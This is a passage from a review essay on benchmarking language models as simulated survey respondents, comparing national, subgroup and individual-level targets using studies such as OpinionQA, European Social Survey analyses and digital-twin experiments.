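Limited information can't explain all of the lost spread. Ziaei estimates that an ideal single-answer guesser with the same descriptions would keep a spread ratio of about 0.31 on average, and Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below that. A model that perfectly minimised cross-entropy, the usual training objective, would learn the whole distribution of answers for each description, and sampling from it would restore the spread. Ziaei's formal argument instead treats cross-entropy as if it led a model to the average answer. In Ziaei's test, raising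 the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased the survey-trained model's ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the training had probably narrowed the model's probabilities.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, offer another explanation. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economic issues. The base models' simulated answers had an average total variation distance of 0.25 to 0.27 from the human ones, against 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained versions. They suggest that post-training teaches a model to play a single assistant character, and that much of the variety is lost when that character has to play every survey respondent. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes a model's output less random, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Using base models isn't an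 easy fix, because by this measure their answers were closer than a uniform guess to the human ones in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

### Adding spread without moving the mean

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tried to correct both the average and the spread of models' answers. They took real respondents' answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and turned each answer into a sentence describing the person's values. Twelve models then answered 35 other questions as these respondents, who came from ten countries.

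The value personas made the averages more accurate. The error in a country's mean answer, as a share of the length of the scale, was 0.164 when the models answered as a typical human, 0.154 when the prompt named the country, 0.138 with personas that gave age, sex and similar details, and 0.108 with value personas. For Ghana, the error fell from 0.210 with the typical-human prompt to 0.121 with value personas. The method requires survey data from the country, so it can't replace a survey where none exists.

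Even with value personas, the answers were much less varied than people's. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature T, which flattens a model's probabilities but also tends to pull the mean towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor that pulls it back:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for option k, rₖ is that option's position on the scale, and qₖ is the corrected probability. T sets the spread, and β takes whatever value keeps the mean where it was. An invented five-point example with T = 2 shows the effect, with rounded shares:

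| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 4% | 10% | 70% | 15% | 3.94 | 0.70 |
| Higher temperature only | 5% | 11% | 17% | 45% | 21% | 3.66 | 1.09 |
| With the correction (β = 0.27) | 3% | 7% | 14% | 48% | 29% | 3.94 | 0.96 |

Abels and colleagues chose T for each question using only the other questions, and the corrected answers came much closer to human variance. The error in the means stayed at 0.108 by construction. A benchmark of national means would therefore give the same score before and after the correction, which is a strong argument for comparing the full distributions.

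The correction makes each simulated person less predictable instead of making the simulated people differ more from one another. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured this problem for other remedies, including higher temperature and richer life stories. With one model, the simulated people's answers were only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent when asked again as those of real people who answered twice, ten days apart. They did not test the correction by Abels and colleagues, but it also flattens each persona's probabilities and may well have the same effect.

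### What a matching total leaves open

The swapped model, which exchanges the answers of city dwellers and villagers, matches country A's distribution perfectly but is wrong about both groups. Real models make a milder version of this mistake. Bang and colleagues simulated respondents to three American surveys and found that the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Within each party, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 41 to 91 per cent of the human figure.

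Errors of this kind can cancel. Suppose two groups of equal size average 2.5 and 3.5, with a variance of 1.44 within each. The total variance is 0.25 + 1.44 = 1.69. A model that puts the averages at 2 and 4, with a variance of 0.69 within each group, has the same total variance (1 + 0.69 = 1.69), even though it doubles the gap between the groups and roughly halves the variance within them.

A model can also match the population on every question without combining the answers the way people do. After Bang and colleagues adjusted two models to reproduce the human totals on every question in one survey, the models' answers on unrelated issues were still 1.54 and 2.43 times as correlated as real people's. A simulated public like this could match every published poll and still contain far too many people who take their party's position on every issue.

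The swapped model also matches the population's mean, so these problems are no reason to go back to comparing means. Defenders of the full distribution can also say that it is most useful for rejecting models. A model may match it only because its errors cancel, but a model that reproduces the population's opinions could not produce a clear mismatch, such as 1.35 per cent against 41 per cent.

Some purposes also require only the total. A ministry that wants to know how many people support a policy can use a model that gets the number right but mixes up who the supporters are. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, trained models on small samples from five surveys and compared the results with the full surveys. The samples differed from the full surveys by an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135. One small model's distance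 fell from 0.808 before training to 0.106 after it, so the model ended up closer to the full survey than the sample it had learned from. Huang and colleagues estimate that their method needs 53 to 69 per cent fewer real respondents for the same accuracy.

If the claim concerns groups, an evaluator can compare distributions within each group. Bang and colleagues adjusted their models to match the answers of Democrats, independents and Republicans separately. This necessarily removed the exaggerated party gap, but the correlations between questions still differed from the human ones by more than sampling error would explain.

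## The case for targets set by social group

A national score is an average over people, so it can hide which groups a model represents poorly. Suppose 30 per cent of a country's people are graduates, and a model scores 0.75 for agreement with graduates and 0.60 for agreement with everyone else. Its national score is 0.645, the same as that of a model that scores 0.645 with both groups. Defenders of subgroup targets worry about models like the first, which reflect the educated and the wealthy while their national scores look acceptable.

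A model can match the full national distribution and still make an error like the swapped model's, which an evaluator can catch only by comparing each group separately.

### OpinionQA

Most group comparisons build on OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to family life, and the answers of 60 groups of Americans defined by traits such as age, income, marital status and religious attendance. The score compares a model's response distribution with each group's, using the same Wasserstein-based measure that Shankar and colleagues later used for Asian opinion. If every answer on a four-option question is one step off, the score is 0.67.

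Santurkar and colleagues distinguish representativeness from steerability. Representativeness is how well a model's default answers, given without a persona prompt, match a group's. Steerability is how well its answers match when the prompt tells it to respond as a member of that group. A model has only one default distribution per question, so it can't match both Democrats and Republicans on gun control, and some inequality in representativeness is unavoidable. Steerability doesn't have this limit, because the model can give a different distribution for each persona.

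"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Two of the OpenAI models show what a national score can miss. OpenAI trained davinci only to predict text, and trained text-davinci-003 further on human feedback.

| Family income | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| $30,000–50,000 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| $50,000–75,000 | 0.784 | 0.702 |
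| $75,000–100,000 | 0.781 | 0.705 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The order of the income groups reverses in the later model. It matches every group less well, but the drop is 0.109 for the poorest group and only 0.069 for the richest. The gaps between groups within each column are small, though. On a four-option question, a gap of 0.016 is about a twentieth of the step from one option to the next.

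The OpenAI models trained on feedback also leaned towards liberal and well-educated people. This fits what OpenAI had published about its raters, many of whom had a college degree and almost none of whom were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues caution that they can't infer the cause from this, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated its production models.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested whether prompting a model to answer as a member of a social group brings its answers closer to that group's. It covered 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, tried three ways of stating the persona, and kept whichever worked best for each question. Most models moved closer to most groups, but by similar amounts, so they still represented some groups better than others.

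In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) later extended the benchmark to more than 14,000 questions from 119 Pew surveys. They used it to test models they had trained on records of which groups responded to which advertisements.

### Fifteen social traits in thirty countries

OpinionQA's original results concern Americans and models that are now obsolete. Wightman and colleagues provide newer evidence by breaking down ten models' agreement with European Social Survey respondents by 15 social variables. Their score compares a model with one person at a time, so a group's score is the average over its members. To compare groups, they subtract the whole sample's score from each group's, then average the difference over the ten models.

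| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most at ease on their household income | People least at ease on it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

On a five-point question, the income gap is about a fifth of a step and the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians is a little under half a step. These differences are modest, but nearly all the social ones are in the same direction, with higher agreement among people with more education, higher incomes, white-collar jobs and financially secure childhoods. Agreement was lower among more religious people, and Muslims had the lowest of any social group, 0.035 below the sample average. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gay rights and gender equality may account for part of the religious gap, since most models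 either refuse to answer these or answer in favour of equal rights.

Not every trait fits the pattern. People on farms or in the countryside scored higher than those in cities or suburbs, and the generations that scored best varied by model.

The gaps between groups are more reliable than the scores themselves. When Wightman and colleagues resampled both the respondents and each model's 20 answers per question, some models' scores changed noticeably, but the gaps stayed stable.

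### Country or class

Richer and better-educated people are not spread evenly across Europe, so the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria might only reflect differences in who lives there. To test this, Wightman and colleagues estimated how likely a person with given social traits was to live in each country, then gave more weight to respondents whose traits were unusual for their own country. This reweighting brings each country's social make-up closer to that of the whole sample. If social make-up explained the national differences, the countries' average scores should have converged.

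Reweighting barely narrowed the differences between countries. The standard deviation of the country averages fell by between 1 per cent (DeepSeek V4) and 15 per cent (Mistral's large model). But the reweighting balanced religious denomination less well than other traits, and denomination has the widest gap of any social variable, so religion may explain more of the national differences than the test shows.

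A second analysis predicted each person's agreement score. Country alone explained from 7.3 per cent of the variation for Mistral's large model to 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The 15 social variables together explained about the same amount or less. Country and the social variables combined explained between 27.8 and 42.8 per cent, so neither kind of target can replace the other.

For six of the ten models, country explained much less on the 21 questions from Schwartz's values questionnaire than on the full set, and much less than the social variables did. These questions describe a person who, for example, values tradition or likes taking risks. The full set also covers topics such as climate change and the European Union, where national politics and media probably have more influence. An evaluator who wants to know whether national or social targets matter more therefore has to decide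 first which questions count as values. The results concern agreement with a model, so they don't show whether country or occupation does more to shape people's own values.

### Scores that reflect the group more than the model

A group can score low simply because its members disagree with one another, even if the model doesn't lean away from the group. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point question. In one group everyone answers 4, and in another, half answer 3 and half answer 5. Both groups average 4, but their agreement scores are 1.0 and 0.8.

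Scores based on distributions can have the opposite fault. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that 43 models answering questions from an American census survey favoured options with certain labels, especially "A". When the responses were averaged over every ordering of the options to remove this bias, the base models gave each option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. Such a model will seem closest to whichever groups are most evenly divided, as one model did with Mongolians.

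This could explain some of OpinionQA's findings. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models best matched people who were poorer, politically moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and that all models matched widowed people and those over 65 badly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the same Pew data, the best-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories and the badly matched groups had the least evenly spread. They suspect that the shift towards wealthy and liberal groups after feedback training was also an artefact of option labels and order. Santurkar and colleagues say their results held when they shuffled the options, so the cause of that shift remains in dispute.

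The education gap, too, may depend on the method. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) had five models estimate what share of people would choose each option in the World Values Survey. All five came closer to people with only early-childhood education than to people with doctorates, with average scores of 78.2 and 73.1 on a 100-point scale, the reverse of the European result. Models tend to spread their estimates too evenly across the options, so they may have matched the least educated best because that group's answers were the most evenly spread.

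Wightman and colleagues kept only each model's most common answer, which rules out the even-spread problem, but the two top-scoring models may still owe some of their agreement to a tendency to answer at the midpoint. This tendency is less certain for Claude Opus 4.7, because an appendix lists Opus 4.6 instead. To test whether answering styles explain the gaps between groups, Wightman and colleagues scored a hypothetical model that always picks the midpoint. It also agreed with some groups more than others, because some groups give more extreme answers, but its pattern of gaps didn't match the real one. The European gaps by class and religion therefore look more reliable than the early American ones.

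### Who draws the groups

Evaluators usually use the categories the survey recorded. Pew's question on race offers five options, one of which is "Other", and the European Social Survey has too few respondents of "other" gender to analyse. Wightman and colleagues cite the communication scholar Brenda Dervin, who argued that research categories are inventions and may mainly serve the people who invent them. People who hold a minority opinion may share a situation that no standard variable records.

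Even sensible categories can miss a failure if the evaluator checks them one at a time. Imagine four groups of equal size:

| | Women in favour | Men in favour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Old | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that answers "in favour" half the time, regardless of whom it simulates, would exactly match the rates for women, men, the young and the old, but would be off by 30 percentage points for each of the four combinations of gender and age.

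The obvious remedy is to cross the variables, but this quickly leaves few respondents in each group. The European Social Survey has about 1,671 respondents per country on average, and only 685 in Cyprus. The table below is based on the generous assumption that every category is the same size. The last column is the standard error of a 50 per cent share in the average country.

| Variables crossed | Groups | People per group, average country | People per group, Cyprus | Standard error |
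|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,671 | 685 | 1.2 points |
| Sex | 2 | 836 | 343 | 1.7 points |
| + four age bands | 8 | 209 | 86 | 3.5 points |
| + five education levels | 40 | 42 | 17 | 7.7 points |
| + ten income bands | 400 | 4 | 2 | 24 points |

Wightman and colleagues leave a cell blank if it has fewer than 30 people. By that rule, Cyprus is blank at the fourth row and the average country at the fifth, with 11 of the 15 variables still unused.

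Real groups also differ in size, which makes the problem worse. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong et al., 2024) describes a medical dataset of 5,000 patients. Of its 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Nearly half of the dataset's 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity have fewer than 25 people. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into "other", so the analysis no longer shows results for the people it was meant to protect.

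### Borrowing from similar groups

Defenders of subgroup targets reply that nobody has to estimate each cell from its own members alone. Older Cypriot women with little schooling probably have something in common with older Cypriot men, and with similar women elsewhere. Multilevel regression makes use of this. It predicts each cell's answer from its traits, then combines the prediction with the cell's own data. In a simple case, the estimate for a cell of n people is

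$$\hat{y} = w\,\bar{y} + (1-w)\,\tilde{y}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Here ȳ is the cell's own average and ỹ is the regression's prediction. σ² is the variance of answers within cells, and τ² is the variance of the cells' true averages around their predictions. Suppose σ² is 1.44 and τ² is 0.09, so σ²/τ² is 16. If a cell's four people average 4.5 and the regression predicts 3.5, then w is 0.2 and the estimate is 3.7. If the cell had 64 people with the same average, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 4.3, because a cell's own average gets more weight when the cell has more people.

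Political scientists usually add a second step, post-stratification, which combines the cells into an estimate for a region:

$$\theta = \sum_c \pi_c\, y_c$$

where y_c is the estimate for cell c and π_c is that cell's share of the region's population. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, describes the two-step procedure as the dominant way to estimate opinion in small regions from survey data. Its usual output is an average, but running it once for each answer option would give a response distribution.

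The second step requires data on how traits combine in the population, but census offices often publish only a few cross-tabulations. If half a town's people are women and half are graduates, the share who are female graduates could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of female graduates support a policy and 40 per cent of everyone else does, support in the town lies somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. Marbach proposes reporting this range instead of assuming how the traits overlap. On Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to tell cantons with high support from those with low support.

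Researchers can also apply pooling to the model's scores. Herlihy and colleagues did this for measures of an AI system's performance, such as its error rate for each group of patients. Their regression has a term for every combination of traits, with a penalty that shrinks terms the data don't support. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than those made separately for each group, especially for small groups.

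The drawback is that a small group with unusual opinions will look more ordinary than it is. In the four-person cell above, the prediction from other people gets 80 per cent of the weight. How much this matters depends on whether the effects of traits add up or interact. In Europe they seem mostly to add up, because Wightman and colleagues predicted agreement scores almost as well without interactions between social variables as with them. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) found strong interactions when it applied multilevel models to 252 people's judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe. The effect of ethnicity depended on gender, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. However, the smaller groups had very few raters, with only ten who were Indigenous. The European result doesn't rule out strong interactions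 in small groups, since a group that makes up 1 per cent of a sample can be very unusual without changing the overall fit much.

### Personas that caricature the group

Researchers using a group target are also tempted to produce the group's answers with a persona prompt. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States, across 16 identities. They collected written answers from members of a group and from outsiders imitating or describing it, then used six measures to check which the model's answers resembled more.

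On the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America, there were 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders than to the group itself in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues suggest that authors seldom state their own identity, so text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name typical of the group usually brought the answers closer to the group's own, which supports this explanation.

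The models' answers also varied less than people's within nearly every group. Across 100 replies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five answer categories. On most measures, raising GPT-4's temperature made its text incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's.

Newer models still have this problem. Bang and colleagues found exaggerated party gaps and too little variety within parties in three models, and the most extreme was GPT-6.1 Sol, queried in October 2026. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in its answers as in real Americans' answers. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform, while the two open models answered them one at a time. But party still explained at least 2.5 times as much of the variation in the open models' answers as in real Americans' answers. *Characterizing the ability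 of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports a related weakness when a model predicts a group's answers directly. Its predictions of average opinion were best for moderates and got worse towards both ideological extremes.

Flattening is a fault in how models imitate groups, and researchers detect it by comparing a persona's answers with the group's real distribution, so it counts against persona prompts more than against subgroup targets. To remedy it, Bang and colleagues stop treating party and demographics as a full description of a person. They give each simulated person a random level of political interest, a set of value priorities and some departures from the party line, with more departures for people who follow politics less. On one survey, an open model's simulated people then answered nearly as consistently as real people do when asked again, and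 their opinions on unrelated issues were about as correlated as real people's. The full pattern of correlations still had an error of 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people.

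## The case for matching individuals

Bang and colleagues made their simulated public more realistic by adding random departures from the party line, but these departures did not match the views of any particular American. Defenders of individual-level matching object to this because they think values belong to individual people. On their view, a model that assigns the right answers to the wrong people misrepresents them, even if its totals are accurate.

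In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) would avoid choosing social groups. They start from what a particular person believes and infer that person's other values.

Shuffling a model's predictions shows that the other benchmarks can't detect whether predictions are matched to the right people. Randomly reassigning the predictions for one question among the same people leaves the mean and the share of each answer exactly the same. Shuffling separately within the city and the countryside also preserves country A's urban and rural distributions, but the predictions then contain no information about a person except which of the two they live in. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this on real data by giving each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study. The model explained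 4.44 per cent of the variation between people before the shuffle, and at most 0.036 per cent in 10,000 shuffles.

### One answer for everyone

Some comparisons with individuals involve no individual prediction. In personalised prediction, the model receives information about a person and predicts that person's answer. Wightman and colleagues instead averaged one fixed answer's agreement over everyone in their survey. For a single question, the average error of a fixed answer a is

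$$f(a) = \sum_k p_k\,|k - a|$$

where pₖ is the share of people who chose option k. The formula contains only shares, so the score doesn't depend on who gave which answer.

This average also rewards the median. Suppose the model raises its answer from a to a + 1. It moves one step away from everyone who answered a or lower, and one step closer to everyone else. If F(a) is the share of people who answered a or lower, then

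$$f(a+1) - f(a) = F(a) - \bigl(1 - F(a)\bigr) = 2F(a) - 1$$

The error falls while F(a) is below one half and rises once F(a) is above it, so it is lowest at the median. Randomising can't reduce the error below that minimum. If a model draws answer a with probability qₐ regardless of the person, its expected error is Σ qₐ f(a). This is a weighted average of the errors of fixed answers, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

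In country A, a model that gives the same answer every time has an error of 2.0 if that answer is 1 or 5, and 1.8 if it is 2, 3 or 4. The totals model, which draws from A's true distribution, has an error of 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.96, so it does worse than the constant model, which always answers 3. This may be why models that leaned towards the midpoint came top in the European study. If the evaluator counts exact matches instead, the best fixed answer is the most common one.

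Personalised prediction removes most of the problem. A model that answers 5 for city dwellers and 1 for villagers has an error of 0.2. If it instead drew at random from the correct distribution for each group, its error would be 0.32. The model therefore still scores better by giving the median answer, although this is now the median among people who share a description.

A personalised model should have to beat the best single answer predicted for everyone before anyone credits it with capturing individual differences. Researchers have rarely checked whether it does. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used models in place of people and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well the average human answer would have predicted those answers.

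### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of personalised prediction. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers first simulated these people with GPT-4o, and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the main results below.

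Park and colleagues gave the model information about a person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 survey questions. To keep it from looking answers up, they removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview script and never showed it the survey answers it had to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
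| The person's short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using an open model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details improved on giving everyone the same answer by only about one percentage point. With interview and survey answers together, Claude closed two-thirds of the gap between giving everyone the best single answer and matching people's consistency in their own answers. This is good evidence that a model can learn about a particular person. Simulations given only demographic details agreed more often with a simulation that knew nothing about the person (75 per cent) than with the person (61 per cent). Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the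 person (73 per cent) than with the simulation that knew nothing about them (64 per cent).

Claude did much worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its error was 0.29 when it had the interview and survey answers, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21, so there was room to do better, but the two-hour interview didn't help Claude predict how someone would behave with money at stake.

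### When the average answer wins

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on the World Values Survey. They turned 253 of its questions into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". For each of 800 respondents, they gave ten models from 2024 up to 200 statements the person had chosen, then had the models predict the person's choices on 39 other questions.

None of the ten models beat choosing the worldwide majority's statement for everyone, which was right 65.0 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 64.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 63.5 per cent. The statements did contain useful information, because finding the respondents most similar to a person and taking their majority view was right 73.7 per cent of the time. A small Llama model trained on other respondents reached 74.7 per cent. Unlike the ten models, both methods could learn from other people's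 answers to the questions they were predicting.

Much of the newer work concerns digital twins, which are models that use a long record of one person's answers to answer new questions as that person. The main public dataset, Twin-2K-500, holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from this dataset had an accuracy of about 0.72, which is 0.88 of the participants' own accuracy on retest.

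*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of the same people and on their digital twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, where error is a fraction of the scale's range.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
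|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographic details, a gain that was not statistically significant. They helped more with correlation, which measures whether the model puts people in the right order. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are each off by one, just like twins that both answer 3, but only the first pair shows who gave the higher answer. The evaluator has to calculate this correlation separately for each question. Otherwise a model can do well just by knowing which questions tend to get high answers.

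Ahn and colleagues compared released predictions from two of these projects and two other datasets with a simple baseline that predicts each participant's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. The first two columns of results are on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | Variation between people explained by the model |
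|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey of 2016, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies, fine-tuned Qwen | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average human answer was more accurate than the twins every time. This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since a researcher with a new question has no human average to use. Even so, most of the twins' accuracy evidently came from predicting what people in general would say.

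Twins can therefore produce a realistic average effect while providing almost no information about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. One tested how the wording of a choice affects decisions, and the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.003. The twins that were most informative about individuals, with a correlation of 0.26, got the direction of the average effect wrong. None of the 12 sets of twins provided enough information about individuals to make up for a study having 10 per cent fewer participants than planned.

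### People who disagree with themselves

Individuals are an awkward standard because they change their answers, and a model can't fairly be blamed for missing differences between people that are only momentary noise. Ahn and colleagues estimated how much of the difference is noise, using questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting each question's average answer, they found that 61.2 per cent of the remaining variance was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise.

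They then split the stable part in two. Differences in how high people tend to answer across most questions accounted for 6.4 percentage points. The other 54.8 points came from stable reactions to particular questions, such as opposing a sugar tax despite usually favouring regulation. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent of this question-specific signal, while the twin recovered about 10 per cent. The twins therefore fail mostly because they don't predict things that people consistently believe.

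The twins did much better when their records were relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the question-specific signal they recovered was 13.4 per cent of the variance between people, compared with 0.4 per cent on 29 other questions. This may explain much of the difference between the twins and Park and colleagues' simulations. A long interview about someone's life and politics predicts their answers on the General Social Survey well but their choices in a game poorly. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, but Peng and colleagues got no improvement from replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, so a better model alone may not be enough.

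Many researchers allow for inconsistency by dividing a model's accuracy by people's accuracy on retest. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that Park and colleagues' original headline figure of 85 per cent was such a ratio, not the share of answers the model got right. These ratios can be high even when everyone is given the same answer. In the newer results, giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3 / 79.5, or 75 per cent. On Twin-2K-500, the average answer reached 92.6 per cent of retest accuracy and the twins 89.0 per cent. It is more informative to measure how far a model moves from the score of the best fixed answer towards the retest score, as the two-thirds figure above does.

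The retest score isn't a strict ceiling either. Someone who says "yes" on 70 per cent of occasions, at random, gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always predicts "yes" for that person is right 70 per cent of the time.

### Scoring people and groups separately

A model's instructions can improve its predictions of individuals while making its group totals worse. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, October 2025) compared eight ways of getting a multiple-choice answer from a model. The researchers used ten open models and four surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany to generate 32 million answers, each simulating a real respondent. They compared each answer with that respondent's own. They also averaged the simulated answers within groups, such as women or the residents of one state, and compared the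 result with the group's response distribution.

Two of the eight methods show the conflict. One has the model name a single option, and the other has it state a probability for every option. The table gives their estimated effects relative to a common older method, which reads the probabilities of the model's first word. The individual score is macro F1, which rewards identifying the people who chose each option and weights rare and common options equally. Group distance is total variation distance, except in the last row, which uses Wasserstein distance.

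| Survey | Individual score, single option | Individual score, stated probabilities | Group distance, single option | Group distance, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vote, 2016 | +0.148 | +0.118 | +0.045 | −0.028 |
| German vote, 2017 | +0.242 | +0.233 | −0.165 | −0.219 |
| German vote, 2025 | +0.218 | +0.216 | −0.287 | −0.296 |
| US social attitudes, 2021 | +0.015 | +0.011 | +0.012 | −0.016 |

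Higher scores are better for individuals, and lower scores are better for groups. In all four surveys, naming a single option was slightly better for individuals and stating probabilities was better for groups. Several of the gaps are tiny, but the pattern makes sense. Suppose 100 people have the same description and each has a 70 per cent chance of voting for one party. Naming the most likely option predicts that all 100 will vote for that party, which is right for 70 of them but gives a total of 100/0. Averaging the stated probabilities gives the correct 70/30.

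An evaluator can still take the most likely option from the stated probabilities, as Ahnert and colleagues did, so this method loses little accuracy about individuals. The evaluator can also use scoring rules to judge the probabilities themselves.

### Accurate individuals, narrow populations

A model can therefore score well on individuals and still simulate the population badly, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. When Claude was given the interview and survey answers, its simulated answers had 87 per cent of the real standard deviation. Its answers to different questions were also too closely related, with an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.12 among the participants.

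Even a model that predicted everyone's stable position perfectly would show less spread than the human answers if it gave single best guesses, because people answer inconsistently. On Twin-2K-500, it would reproduce 61.2 per cent of the variance, or 78 per cent of the standard deviation (√0.612 = 0.78). Widening the spread doesn't necessarily improve the predictions. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but Ahn and colleagues found that the question-specific signal recovered by the fine-tuned model fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent of the variance between people.

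Defenders of individual matching can reply that a model should assign probabilities to each person's possible answers, and that sampling from those probabilities would restore the spread of answers. This works only if the probabilities are right, and an evaluator would have to check them against the full distribution as well as against individuals.

An average error across individuals can also hide the people the model predicts worst. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale. Random draws from a population distribution did worse, at 0.68, but they are a weak baseline, and two small models scored 0.47 without seeing any posts. GPT-4's error was about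 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Defenders of matching individuals can fairly say that the evaluators found this failure only because they had individual scores to break down.

### Cost and consent

Individual matching requires a lot of data from each person. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and first round of questions, and another $30 for the retest. Shorter interviews would probably have been enough, since randomly deleting 80 per cent of each transcript cut accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Using existing surveys is cheaper still. Jiang and colleagues' dataset covers 93,279 people, but it has no repeated answers, so it can't be used to separate stable opinions from noise.

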